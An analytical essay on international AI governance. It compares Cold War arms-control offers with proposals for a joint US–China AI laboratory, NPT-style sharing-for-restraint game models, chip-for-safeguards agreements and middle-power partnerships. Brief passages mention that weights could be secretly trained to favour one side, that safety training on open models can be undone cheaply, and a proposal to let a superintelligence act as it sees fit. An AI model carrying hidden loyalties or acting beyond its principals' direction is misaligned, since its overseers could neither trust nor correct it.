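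In Geneva, Reagan proposed "open laboratories," meaning that each country's scientists could visit the other's missile-defence research. The Soviets declined, although accepting would have let them learn more without giving up any missiles. Gorbachev was willing to open Soviet laboratories too if the two governments first banned space weapons, so secrecy was not the main obstacle. He saw no sense in helping the Americans develop a system he wanted to stop. His scientists had also told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat it cheaply.

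The Americans could also have shown that they were willing to share technology by relaxing their controls on some of the ordinary machinery that Gorbachev complained about. He would have learned little about missile defence from this, but it would have been better evidence than another promise.

Reagan blamed ideology. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the second morning at Reykjavik records that he quoted Marx and argued that Soviet leaders had always wanted a communist world. He added that the United States had proposed eliminating nuclear weapons nineteen times while it alone had them, and that Moscow had refused each time. Reagan thought the offers of the 1940s proved American good faith, but Gromyko had objected to a plan that let the United States keep its bombs until the end. Gorbachev complained about Reagan's call for a crusade against socialism. He then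 said that each country had the right to organize its society as it wished, and the two leaders went back to discussing missiles.

Ideology affected the outcome mainly through the export controls, which existed because the Soviet Union was communist. But Gorbachev's argument did not depend on ideology, since he thought Washington also kept its best technology from fellow democracies. Two days after the summit, he told the Soviet leadership that Reagan was a class enemy with a "caveman outlook," but in the same report called the meeting a breakthrough.

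The argument that ideology and secrecy prevented agreement is stronger for 1946. Baruch's inspectors would have needed free access across a closed police state to search for uranium and hidden plants. Stalin might have refused that even if the Americans had agreed to destroy their bombs first.

By 30 October 1986 Gorbachev was ready to let the Americans test missile defences in the air and on the ground, though not in space. The concession came too late, because the scandal over Reagan's secret arms sales to Iran soon broke, and the adviser working on the president's plans to eliminate missiles lost his job. The two leaders still signed a treaty in December 1987 that eliminated their medium-range missiles. Each country sent inspectors to watch the other destroy them, so neither had to depend on what a future government might choose to share.

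## The proposal for a joint US–China AI laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose that the United States and China develop frontier AI together, so that both get each new model at the same time. Reagan's offer to share missile defence, by contrast, asked Gorbachev to wait years for a technology that did not yet exist. The essay closes with the 1985 Geneva summit, where Reagan asked Gorbachev on a walk whether their countries could unite against an alien invasion, and Gorbachev agreed that they could. Goldstein and Salib do not mention that Gorbachev doubted the missile defence offer at the same summit.

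### The case for building AI together

Goldstein and Salib start from the danger of an AI race. They argue that a country with far better AI than its rival might become militarily unbeatable and could annihilate the rival in a war. A government that saw itself falling behind might therefore attack early, before its chances got worse.

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) compares AI competition to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent with all ten miles to go, has good reason to run, but two runners at the starting line would do better to cancel the race. Many Americans had drawn the opposite conclusion in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones. They wanted the United States to race harder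 because China had caught up.

One objection is that a lead in AI may compound. Suppose AI that is 5 percent better wins a country an extra 5 percent of world output, while AI that is 10 percent better wins it an extra 20 percent. Goldstein and Salib answer that the first steps away from a tie would then be worth the least, and that the rival can match them. But a country must take those first steps to reach the larger gain, so compounding is a reason to race early unless the rival can keep up.

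Their argument therefore depends on how large each government thinks the lead is. In March 2025, Goldstein and Salib themselves thought that the best publicly known Chinese model was a generation behind the best American one. A government that believed it was far ahead would have little reason to stop, like the runner near the finish in the footrace.

*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) makes a related case for agreeing early. It argues that while neither country knows who would win, both should prefer sharing future power to gambling on it. Like insurance against a lightning strike, such a deal must be made before the outcome is known, and its expected benefit shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer.

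China may also not be in the race that Goldstein and Salib want to stop. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI) but want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely to "US-associated actors." It adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. If China is not racing, it would still benefit from American models, but Washington would have less to fear from it and so less reason to share them.

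Goldstein and Salib next reject disarmament. When Russia and the United States limited nuclear weapons in the New START treaty, they could spend the savings on schools or hospitals. But giving up frontier AI would mean giving up the medical and scientific advances it might bring, as well as a weapon.

This is a strong argument against stopping AI altogether, but a weaker one against limiting only the most dangerous systems. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They use the time to make the technology safe and spread its power widely (80000_Hours, 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). People could keep using weaker models in the meantime, though they would wait longer for discoveries that only a stronger model could make.

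The third premise is that software can be copied at almost no cost. A leader could therefore let its rival catch up at once by sending it the latest model. The main drawback for the leader would be losing a military and commercial advantage.

A simple promise to exchange models would also fail because either side could secretly build a better model and share an inferior one. Reagan's offer had the same weakness. Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world. Each country could then be confident of having the best AI as long as it had the laboratory's latest model.

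How far each country could trust the other depends on what the other would gain by cheating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In his model the two countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Babic and Wong (2026) think AI is closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter prefers to cooperate if he trusts the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe the problem as one of trust, and argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

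A joint laboratory would make the situation more like a stag hunt if neither country could gain much from a secret project. If a small, hidden team could overtake the laboratory, each country would again have an incentive to cheat.

### What Goldstein and Salib would build

The laboratory would combine the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading company from each country. Goldstein and Salib suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek, and call the result OpenSeek. It would offer the highest pay and the most computing power to attract the best researchers from both countries. Companies normally worry about their researchers talking to competitors at parties, but in a joint laboratory these conversations would help both owners.

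Both governments would put their AI investments into the laboratory, which would quickly have the world's largest stock of compute. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Goldstein and Salib also expect it to be more careful about safety, since neither country would need to cut corners to keep up with the other.

In the March essay, the laboratory would have two chief executives, one from each country, and the countries would share control and tax revenue equally. The April essay omits these details and adds the government funding, the two versions and the division of compute. Neither essay explains who would decide if the two sides disagreed. The Institute for Law & AI has since republished Goldstein and Salib's April essay with its argument unchanged.

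### The same weights with nine times the compute

Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to split inference compute roughly equally, which they call perhaps the most ambitious part of the plan. Without such a split, two countries with the same model could run very different numbers of copies. Suppose both hold the same weights, but one has 90 units of compute and the other has 10. If each unit can run 1,000 copies of the model, the first country can run 90,000 copies and the second 10,000.

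Both countries now use the model to look for security flaws in their critical software, a job that would take one copy 900,000 days. The first country finishes in 10 days and the second in 90. If they use much the same software, the first country has up to 80 days to attack the second through flaws it has not yet found.

Nine times the compute may bring less than nine times the advantage. Running more copies of an AI does not shorten a biology experiment that takes a month. If the value of the work grew only with the square root of the number of copies, nine times as many copies would bring three times the advantage.

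The gap matters more for the next model, because many of the chips that run a model can also train one. If training a successor takes 9,000 unit-days, the first country can do it in 100 days. The second needs 900 days, almost two and a half years, and cannot run the current model on those chips in the meantime. With 50 units each, both would need 180 days.

To reach an equal split, the first country would have to hand over 40 of its 90 units, or the second would have to acquire 80 more. The first option would be especially hard for the United States. The paper *2028* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, calls compute the most important ingredient for developing AI and notes that the American government restricts China's access to it. The United States would have to reverse that policy to carry out Goldstein and Salib's plan.

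The proposal also does not specify which machines the split would cover. If it covered only the laboratory's machines, American cloud companies could run many more copies elsewhere. If it covered every AI data centre, the two governments would have to count and control private property on a vast scale. China also has about four times as many people as the United States, so an equal split between the countries would give each American roughly four times as much compute as each Chinese citizen.

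### Where the two versions would still disagree

Developers first train a base model on an enormous amount of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning could make the Chinese version avoid criticism of the Communist Party while the American version discussed such criticism freely.

Some differences of this kind already exist. In Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the Taiwanese computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee expects models everywhere to reflect political and cultural values, including Western sensitivities about race and gender. A model can still be useful despite political limits. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes how observers expected censorship to handicap Baidu's Ernie chatbot when it launched, but Chinese models have since found users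 around the world.

However, the partners could not leave every political choice to fine-tuning. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's binding rules for public AI services also cover the data used to train the base model and the labelling of that data. Regulators can inspect the data and the algorithms. Once the laboratory offered a Chinese version to the public, the shared base model would probably come under these rules.

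The two governments would therefore have to agree on what data to train the base model on. Accounts of the 1989 killings in Beijing are one example. If the laboratory left them out, American engineers would have to add them through further training. If it included them, Chinese engineers could train their version not to discuss them, but some users might still get around that training. Including them is probably easier, because training a model to withhold a fact usually takes less work than filling a large gap in its knowledge. But Beijing would have to approve a base model trained on material it bans.

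The two governments would also have to agree on what the model should refuse to do. Neither wants it to help a terrorist make a pathogen, but both countries' security services might want its help with cyberattacks, and each would fear the other using it that way. The laboratory could try to keep dangerous skills out of the base model, though the model would lose some defensive skills too. Refusals added by fine-tuning would be less dependable. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) reports that researchers have redirected openly available models towards harmful uses on limited budgets. A government with the weights and its own data centres could do at least as much.

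The hardest choice is whose instructions the model should follow. If each country's version obeys its own government, each government can use it to plan a war against the other. If the base model refuses to help harm either partner, the two must agree on what counts as harm, and their disagreement over Taiwan becomes a dispute about the model's instructions. Each would also worry that the other's engineers had secretly trained the model to favour their own side. Both could inspect the weights, but nobody can yet reliably rule out hidden behaviour in a large model that way.

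Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a rule that the model must not be loyal to any single country or person. Such basic rules would need a two-thirds vote of the project's members and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. In a laboratory with two equal owners, either could block the rules, so a disagreement might stop the next model from appearing.

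OscarD, a commenter on Forethought and finm's post, would avoid two versions by building one "consensus" superintelligence. Both countries would choose texts for its moral education and then let it act as it saw fit. He supposes that each side sincerely believes it is right, so each would expect a fair process to lead the model to its own view. That expectation might help the two governments sign, but at least one would later be disappointed, having handed power to a system it could no longer direct. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate this closely, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe.

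Two versions could settle much of the disagreement about what citizens may read, but they would do little about how armies and police use AI, where different political principles could become a threat.

### Secret projects and espionage

Goldstein and Salib expect a secret project to be hard to hide, because the most powerful models will probably require large industrial sites. They also think the partners need to watch only for models better than the laboratory's own, which is easier than tracking every model in both countries. They cite New START as a precedent for verification but admit that its inspections broke down over the war in Ukraine.

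But the joint laboratory would make such a project easier to start. The project's engineers could begin with the world's best weights and use methods they had learned at the laboratory. Equal inference compute would also give each country a legitimate reason to own huge data centres, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. An August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers makes a similar point against plans for deterring superintelligence, arguing that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than supporters of those plans admit.

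American critics of arms control doubt that both sides would obey the rules. NIPP (2026), a security think tank, argues that American courts would enforce an AI agreement while the Communist Party would ensure that China ignored it. It also argues that China wants limits because China is behind in models and hardware. If so, a joint laboratory would help China even more than limits would, because it would give China the model it lacks.

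The best reply is that a secret project would need top researchers and a great deal of compute, and the laboratory would already have much of both. If a hundred leading engineers left at once, their colleagues would notice. This would make a large project hard to hide, but would offer less protection against a small team with an unexpected idea.

The laboratory would share its most valuable secrets with both countries, so neither would need to steal them. Chinese and American researchers also publish together more often than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But visitors could learn about chip factories, defences against hackers or how the other government uses its version of the AI. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman raises this problem about inspections under the AI 2040 plan, which would require each side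 to trust the other not to use them to gather intelligence. The laboratory could keep military work in separate national sites, but this would make secret projects easier to hide.

### Unequal partners, private owners and new leaders

The United States would bring far more compute, and DeepSeek's main distinction in early 2025 was making good models cheaply. If both partners got the same model and inference compute, Americans would soon ask why they were paying for China to catch up.

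Forethought's plan avoids this by tying votes to investment. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. China could join later but would not be a founding member, because Forethought presumes that Washington would not accept it as one. Beijing would be hard to persuade to join on these terms, since the United States alone could outvote it on most decisions, much as Gromyko feared in 1946.

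A better answer for a laboratory of equals would be to let the partner with less compute pay more in cash, while both keep equal votes and equal copies. That could settle the commercial complaint, but it would not compensate Washington for losing a military lead. American leaders would still have to prefer avoiding a race to winning one.

Goldstein and Salib want to merge companies that neither government owns. In their essays, they do not explain how investors would be compensated or what would happen if a company refused. Some owners might object on principle. Anthropic considers it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and researchers who share that view might resign rather than join.

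Under Forethought's plan, the project would hire companies to develop the model and would own what they make. It would offer them training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise expect, which is probably the most practical way to win over reluctant owners. Companies outside the project could still overtake it, so the project's members would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib propose no such ban, which means their laboratory would have to stay ahead of every private competitor.

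A new American president or Chinese leader might regard the arrangement as a mistake. Friedman argues that monitoring can reveal a broken rule but does not give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as its leaders and relative power change. Goldstein and Salib's proposal partly answers this, because a country that left would lose its share of the next model. The benefits would arrive regularly, so a new leader could see what the country would give up by leaving. This incentive would be weakest for a leader who thought the country could build the next model alone.

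By July 2026 neither government was moving towards such a laboratory. According to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), Washington was using export controls to decide who could use the best American models, while Beijing was moving to keep its most capable models closed. In September Elon Musk called for American and Chinese laboratories to cooperate, but experts thought a sweeping deal unlikely at the coming summit (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*).

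### If one partner leaves

Suppose a crisis over Taiwan leads one government to withdraw after the laboratory has run for three years. If each country has a copy of the weights, both keep the model. Neither can recall the other's copy or enforce the limits they agreed on, and each can retrain its version as it likes. Both can also copy most of the training data, although either government might forbid the export of its citizens' records or insist that the other delete them.

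The staff would be harder to divide. When the Soviet Union withdrew its specialists from China in 1960, the Chinese were left with unfinished work they had not mastered. But after three years at a joint laboratory, engineers from both countries would know how to train a frontier model. In 2015 a team led by Kaiming He at Microsoft Research Asia introduced deep residual nets, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with greatly advancing deep learning. People with such skills can take them to another employer or country. Some would prefer to stay, and governments might try to stop others from leaving.

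If the laboratory broke up, its computing centres would stay where they were, and the host government could seize them in a day. Their location would therefore matter more than any ownership clause. If they were all in the United States, China would leave with an excellent model but perhaps too few chips to run it widely. If half were in each country, both could continue, at least until they needed new chips.

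Forethought proposes two safeguards against a seizure. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, and leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut down the data centres. With only two members, these safeguards would let either one stop the other's AI. Each country would have much more to lose by leaving, but its hospitals and power grids would depend on the goodwill of its main rival. Goldstein and Salib want both powers to possess the technology securely, and these safeguards would undermine that aim.

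Independent copies make leaving safer for both sides, since neither has to fear that only the other will have the best model. They also make leaving more tempting, because the country that leaves keeps its copy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a way to weigh these effects by comparing how much defecting first would raise a side's chance of winning the race under different agreements. It notes that a quick response by the other side reduces that gain.

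In the earlier example, each country had 50 units of compute and needed 180 days to train a successor. If one started secretly and the other found out and started 30 days later, the first would finish 30 days ahead. With a 90–10 split, the stronger country would finish 800 days ahead even if both started on the same day. With equal weights but unequal compute, the stronger country would therefore still have a lot to gain by leaving. Equal compute would remove most of that gain if each side could quickly detect a secret training run.

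A split would be worst just after a breakthrough, while only the country that had trained the new model had a copy. The laboratory could reduce that risk by sending copies of the partly trained model to both countries every day, but either government could then leave at any time with an up-to-date model.

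## Sharing by the leading state in return for restraint by the others

Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would give the United States and China every new model at the same time. A leading state could instead share only part of what it knows, on condition that other states stay out of the most dangerous work. Governments made this kind of bargain over nuclear weapons in 1968.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

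The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began as an American and Soviet plan to stop other countries from getting the bomb. By the end of 1966 the two governments, though ideological enemies, had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to any state without it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how other countries turned this plan into a trade. They objected that the original plan would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. The superpowers could not ignore them, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within ten years.

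The superpowers began revising the draft Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the second half of 1967. Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not making any. The checks must not hamper those countries' economic development. Article IV commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968.

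Dane Swango, who has studied the negotiations, doubts that this was a trade. He argues that Washington had not committed to helping countries that joined, and notes that it shared nuclear technology with some that stayed outside. But he also reports that many governments said they could not join unless they received something in return, so the promise helped win their agreement, whatever Washington meant by it. After India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, most suppliers began to help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements, which made the treaty work much more like a trade.

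Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Some of the others rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, so access to civilian technology can't be the only reason they have not built weapons. Several studies even find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. One of these studies also finds that countries in the NPT are less likely to start a weapons programme, but that may be because governments that never wanted nuclear weapons were more willing to join.

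### Why a leader might share

Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to ask whether a similar trade could prevent an AI race. In the model, two states, a leader and a follower, each have some number of units of AI knowledge, and the gap is how many more the leader has. At some unknown level of knowledge, a state reaches "transformative AI," a breakthrough that changes the balance of power and ends the race.

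Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. Both learn whether anyone has made a discovery, and whether anyone's research has caused an accident that harms both.
3. Both learn whether a discovery has produced transformative AI.
4. The state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

The two states split the benefit of the knowledge they both have, while the leader gets all the benefit of its extra knowledge. The winner of the race benefits in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss.

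Under the proposed deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the discovery that produces transformative AI. If the leader fails to share or the follower does research, the deal ends for good and both states race.

The follower gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is certain to win. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting and the follower receives only technology the leader has already tested.

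### A worked example

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research costs 1 per period and has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery. One discovery in ten is transformative AI. A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period, or 0.45 to each state if they share it. Each state's research causes both of them an expected accident loss of 0.25. The winner gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4. Both states value a benefit in the next period at 95 percent of its value now.

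A shared unit adds 0.45 to the follower's payoff in every later period, which is worth 0.45 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 8.55 today. Under the deal, the follower has a 36 percent chance of receiving a unit in each period, worth 3.08 on average. Accidents reduce its payoff by 0.25. The leader also has a 4 percent chance of winning, which would lower the follower's payoff by 76 in today's terms, or 3.04 on average. The follower therefore loses about 0.21 per period. The deal has a 96 percent chance of continuing each period, so its total value to the follower is −0.21 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about −2.4. The follower expects to lose the race eventually, so it accepts the deal only if racing would be worse.

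The other values below come from solving the model for a race in the same way. They leave out the benefits of knowledge that each state already has. The leader's values apply just after a discovery, when it must decide whether to share.

| Gap | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower: deal | Follower: race | Leader: share | Leader: withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 | Follower races |
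| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 | Deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | Leader withholds |

Stafford and Trager found that the deal holds only when the follower is two units behind. A follower one unit behind has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. At a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that avoiding a race is not worth the knowledge it would have to share. Even at a gap of two, the leader's margin is only 0.8 out of about 44.

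Suppose the gap is two, but the leader's intelligence agencies estimate it at three. The leader expects 44.4 from withholding and 43.9 from sharing, so it withholds. The follower then races, and the leader gets 43.1. Similarly, a follower that believed it was only one unit behind would start a race worth −4.7 to it, when the deal was worth −2.4. Either error ends an agreement that would have benefited both states.

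Better intelligence would prevent these mistakes, but it would not always make a race less likely. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. In this example, an accurate estimate would save the deal if the gap were two and prevent it if the gap were one.

The result also depends on how useful ordinary AI knowledge is. In the example, the follower loses 1.25 per period from research, including accidents, and gains knowledge worth 3.42 on average, so it would race even with almost no chance of winning. If knowledge were worth much less, a distant follower would give up on its own and the leader would not need to share anything. If accidents did enough damage, the leader might share even with a very distant follower, to prevent it from causing more.

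Higher stakes can make a sharing deal easier to reach. If losing the race reduced a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the leader would get 45.0 by withholding at a gap of one, more than the 43.9 it would get by sharing. It would also withhold at larger gaps, because losing would hurt it less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds instead that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. The results are compatible because both states give up the prize in a pause, whereas the leader in Stafford and Trager's model shares to make sure of winning it.

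Yotov (2025) also finds, in a model, that the leader blocks a technology transfer if it is far ahead, neither country's output is secure, and the follower has limited capacity to absorb advanced technology. Stafford and Trager's results in *The IAEA Solution* should still count as preliminary, because the Centre for the Governance of AI's page for the paper repeats the draft's abstract and names no journal.

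### How the deal could work without inspections

Stafford and Trager test a version in which the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing research. A follower that cheats must still pay for the research, and it cannot make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing that it cheated. An accident would also expose it. If transformative AI is probably far off, or accidents are likely or damaging, cheating is not worthwhile. Otherwise it is, and the leader, expecting the follower to cheat, refuses to share.

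In another version, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader has to share a unit on fixed dates, whether or not it has recently discovered anything. This can work too, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share. The follower cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal ends. Stafford and Trager tested the two kinds of secrecy separately, which leaves open whether a deal could survive both at once.

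Monitoring matters more if both sides agree to stop than if the leader continues. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a mutual pause in which the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that started cheating after a year would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The leader therefore has less and less time to discover the cheating and respond. In Gan's example, the burden of monitoring well enough to deter cheating outweighs the agreement's benefits after about 19 months. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader never stops, so a follower that cheats has to catch a leader that is still advancing. In return for less inspection, the follower must accept that the leader will reach transformative AI first.

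The leader could also pay the follower to stay out of the race. But the gap would grow until the follower was too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would start racing before the gap became too wide, and the leader, expecting this, would stop paying even earlier. In some cases this reasoning prevents any deal. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the follower close enough to race if the leader breaks its promise.

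Hosted access has much the same weakness as payment, because the follower gets no better at building its own models unless it learns a lot from the hosted model's answers.

### When one breach is worth more than continuing

An agreement to share survives if each side values the agreement's future benefits more than the gain from one breach. Let *C* be what a country gets per period while the agreement lasts, *T* what it gets in the period when it breaches, and *R* what it gets per period in the race that follows. A country gets the most in the period when it breaches and the least during the race, so *T* > *C* > *R*. The country values a benefit of 1 in the next period at *δ* now, where *δ* is between 0 and 1.

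Continuing for ever is worth *C* + *δC* + *δ*²*C* and so on, which adds up to *C*/(1 − *δ*). A breach is worth *T* + *δR*/(1 − *δ*). Continuing is at least as good when

*C*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δR*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*).

Gan uses illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for cooperation, 3.2 for a successful breach and 1.0 for a race. Gan's game has only one round, but if a country received these amounts in every period, *δ* would need to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32, so even a fairly impatient government would keep cooperating.

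But this assumes the partner will keep its word. Let *q* be the country's estimate of the probability that the partner will still honour the agreement in the next period. If the partner does not, both race from then on. The condition becomes *δq* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*), so distrust has the same effect as impatience.

Suppose a government has a *δ* of 0.8 and thinks its partner has a 90 percent chance of honouring the agreement each period. Continuing is then worth 5.4 more than an immediate race, while a breach is worth only 2.2 more. If a coup or a reckless decision lowers that estimate to 30 percent, continuing is worth only 2.0 more than a race, and the government does better to breach first. The payoffs and both countries' principles are the same, and only the government's judgement of its partner's leaders has changed, much as Khrushchev's opinion of Mao did in 1958. The partner may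 notice the new distrust and become more likely to breach as well.

In this example the government would continue as long as *q* was at least 40 percent. If the partner might cheat while the government was still complying, leaving the government with only 0.6 in that period, *q* would have to be at least 49 percent.

Distrust can also change how much harm a country expects if it loses. Suppose the follower in the earlier example comes to believe that the leader's rulers would use transformative AI against it, and doubles its estimate of the harm from losing from 4 to 8 per period. At a gap of two, the deal is now worth −37.0 to the follower and a race is worth −34.3, so it races. It would accept the deal at a gap of three, but the leader still prefers to withhold at that gap, so no gap is acceptable to both.

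Even if the technology and the lead stayed the same, ideological divergence could have this effect by making the follower more afraid of living under its rival's power. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also links hostility to risk, with a model in which a follower facing a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

### What the follower can do with the knowledge

A follower close behind the leader has little reason to accept restraint, and even less if it can already copy much of what the leader discovers. In Gan's scenario, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's work even without an agreement. Gan infers this figure from assumptions about the two countries, but if the share is high, the leader is offering little that the follower can't already get.

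The follower may also learn enough to enter the race more effectively. In Stafford and Trager's model, each discovery builds on the one before, so every discovery the leader shares brings the follower closer to transformative AI. The gap stays constant only if the follower keeps its promise and the leader's older discoveries do not help the follower skip a step. Sharing civilian nuclear technology carries a similar danger, but inspectors can look for the plants that make bomb material. AI research has no equally obvious sign that distinguishes dangerous work from ordinary work.

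The deal could also leave the follower too weak to keep the leader sharing. The model assumes that a follower can stop research for many periods and then resume as productively as before. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that weapon designers' skills partly depend on continued practice, and AI researchers may need practice too. If the follower's researchers lost their skills, its threat to race would weaken even though it kept receiving the leader's discoveries, and the leader could stop sharing. Letting the follower do safer research might preserve those skills, but it would also make forbidden research easier to hide.

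### Chips in return for safeguards

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would control AI chips instead of knowledge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. An international agency would set safety and security standards for training frontier models and check whether countries met them. The countries that make the most advanced chips would sell them in large numbers only to countries that met the standards. Belfield compares chips to enriched uranium because both are difficult to produce and come from few suppliers. He names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the main producers.

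The producers would provide chips, and the buyers would regulate their own AI companies and accept audits. A buyer caught breaking the rules would get no more chips until it complied again. Belfield argues that stockpiling would not help it much, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. He also suggests building a processor into each chip that would need regular outside approval, without which the chip would slow down or stop working. Iran kept its F-14s flying for decades after an embargo, but a country with these chips might lose the use of them within days.

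Access would depend on what a country did with the chips, so a change of government would not by itself end it. Politics in the producing countries could cause more trouble. Many stages of production have only one supplier, so a change of government in a single producing country could weaken the whole arrangement. Suppliers can also change their terms after a buyer has adjusted to them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that in April 2025 the United States banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to meet earlier American rules. A buyer that remembers this may doubt that meeting the standards will secure its supply.

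Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside at first, because of general hostility, its objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. His plan would still give China a way to regain access, which he says the existing controls don't. But China would have less reason to accept inspections if it expected to make good enough chips itself. Belfield also admits that his plan would encourage countries to smuggle chips or build their own.

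More chips would also make a breach more dangerous. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the paused leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The agency would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter the follower from cheating.

### Benefits through an international agency

Belfield's proposed agency would also promote research and share AI's benefits, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Stafford and Trager similarly propose that leading states share technical knowledge and ways of using AI safely with states that agree in return not to carry out certain research. The IAEA already helps countries new to nuclear power prevent accidents and protect their fuel from theft, which also makes their neighbours safer.

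Such an agency could end hosted access, but a country whose politics turned hostile would keep the safety methods its engineers had already learned. Those methods might still reduce the risk of an accident that harmed others.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* lists differences in governing ideology among the obstacles to cooperation between states. An agency could reduce this problem by checking specific practices rather than how countries choose their rulers, as the IAEA does when it inspects reactors. Agreeing on what counts as misuse of AI would be harder, because some governments would object to a member using a shared model to monitor its political opponents, while others would call that ordinary policing. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) conclude that it is too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, verification or an international monopoly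 would be the most feasible way to govern AI.

### A partnership of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for middle-sized economies to build frontier models together. It estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. One frontier training run may cost $6.6 billion by 2028, and the computing cluster for it may cost more than $20 billion. Few countries could afford a series of such runs on their own.

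Members would contribute money, computing centres, data and researchers in return for guaranteed access to the models, perhaps in proportion to their contributions. The partnership's purpose is to keep them from depending on American or Chinese companies that could restrict their service. It would not require members to give up AI research.

The founding members would decide whether to license the models, host them centrally or publish them openly. Only central hosting would let them reliably cut off a member whose government turned hostile. The blueprint has no rules for expelling a member or dividing assets when one leaves. A country that left would presumably keep the data centres on its territory and most of its own researchers, so its departure could weaken the partnership even if it lost access to future models.

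The partnership would still depend on American chips, so Washington could slow it down by refusing to sell them, whatever the members had promised one another. Abecassis and colleagues argue that cutting off access is harder when several states with different interests share control of a technology than when one state controls it. Shared control may protect a member whose new government is merely unpopular, but it would also make it harder for the others to act against one that had become dangerous.

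Middle powers could improve their bargaining position with Washington by pooling their efforts. In Stafford and Trager's example, the leader shares nothing with a follower too far behind to threaten it, and most middle powers are probably that far behind on their own. Together they might get close enough for Washington to offer them something in return for restraint, although they would have less reason to accept as they got closer.

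## Exchange of AI safety information between Washington and Beijing

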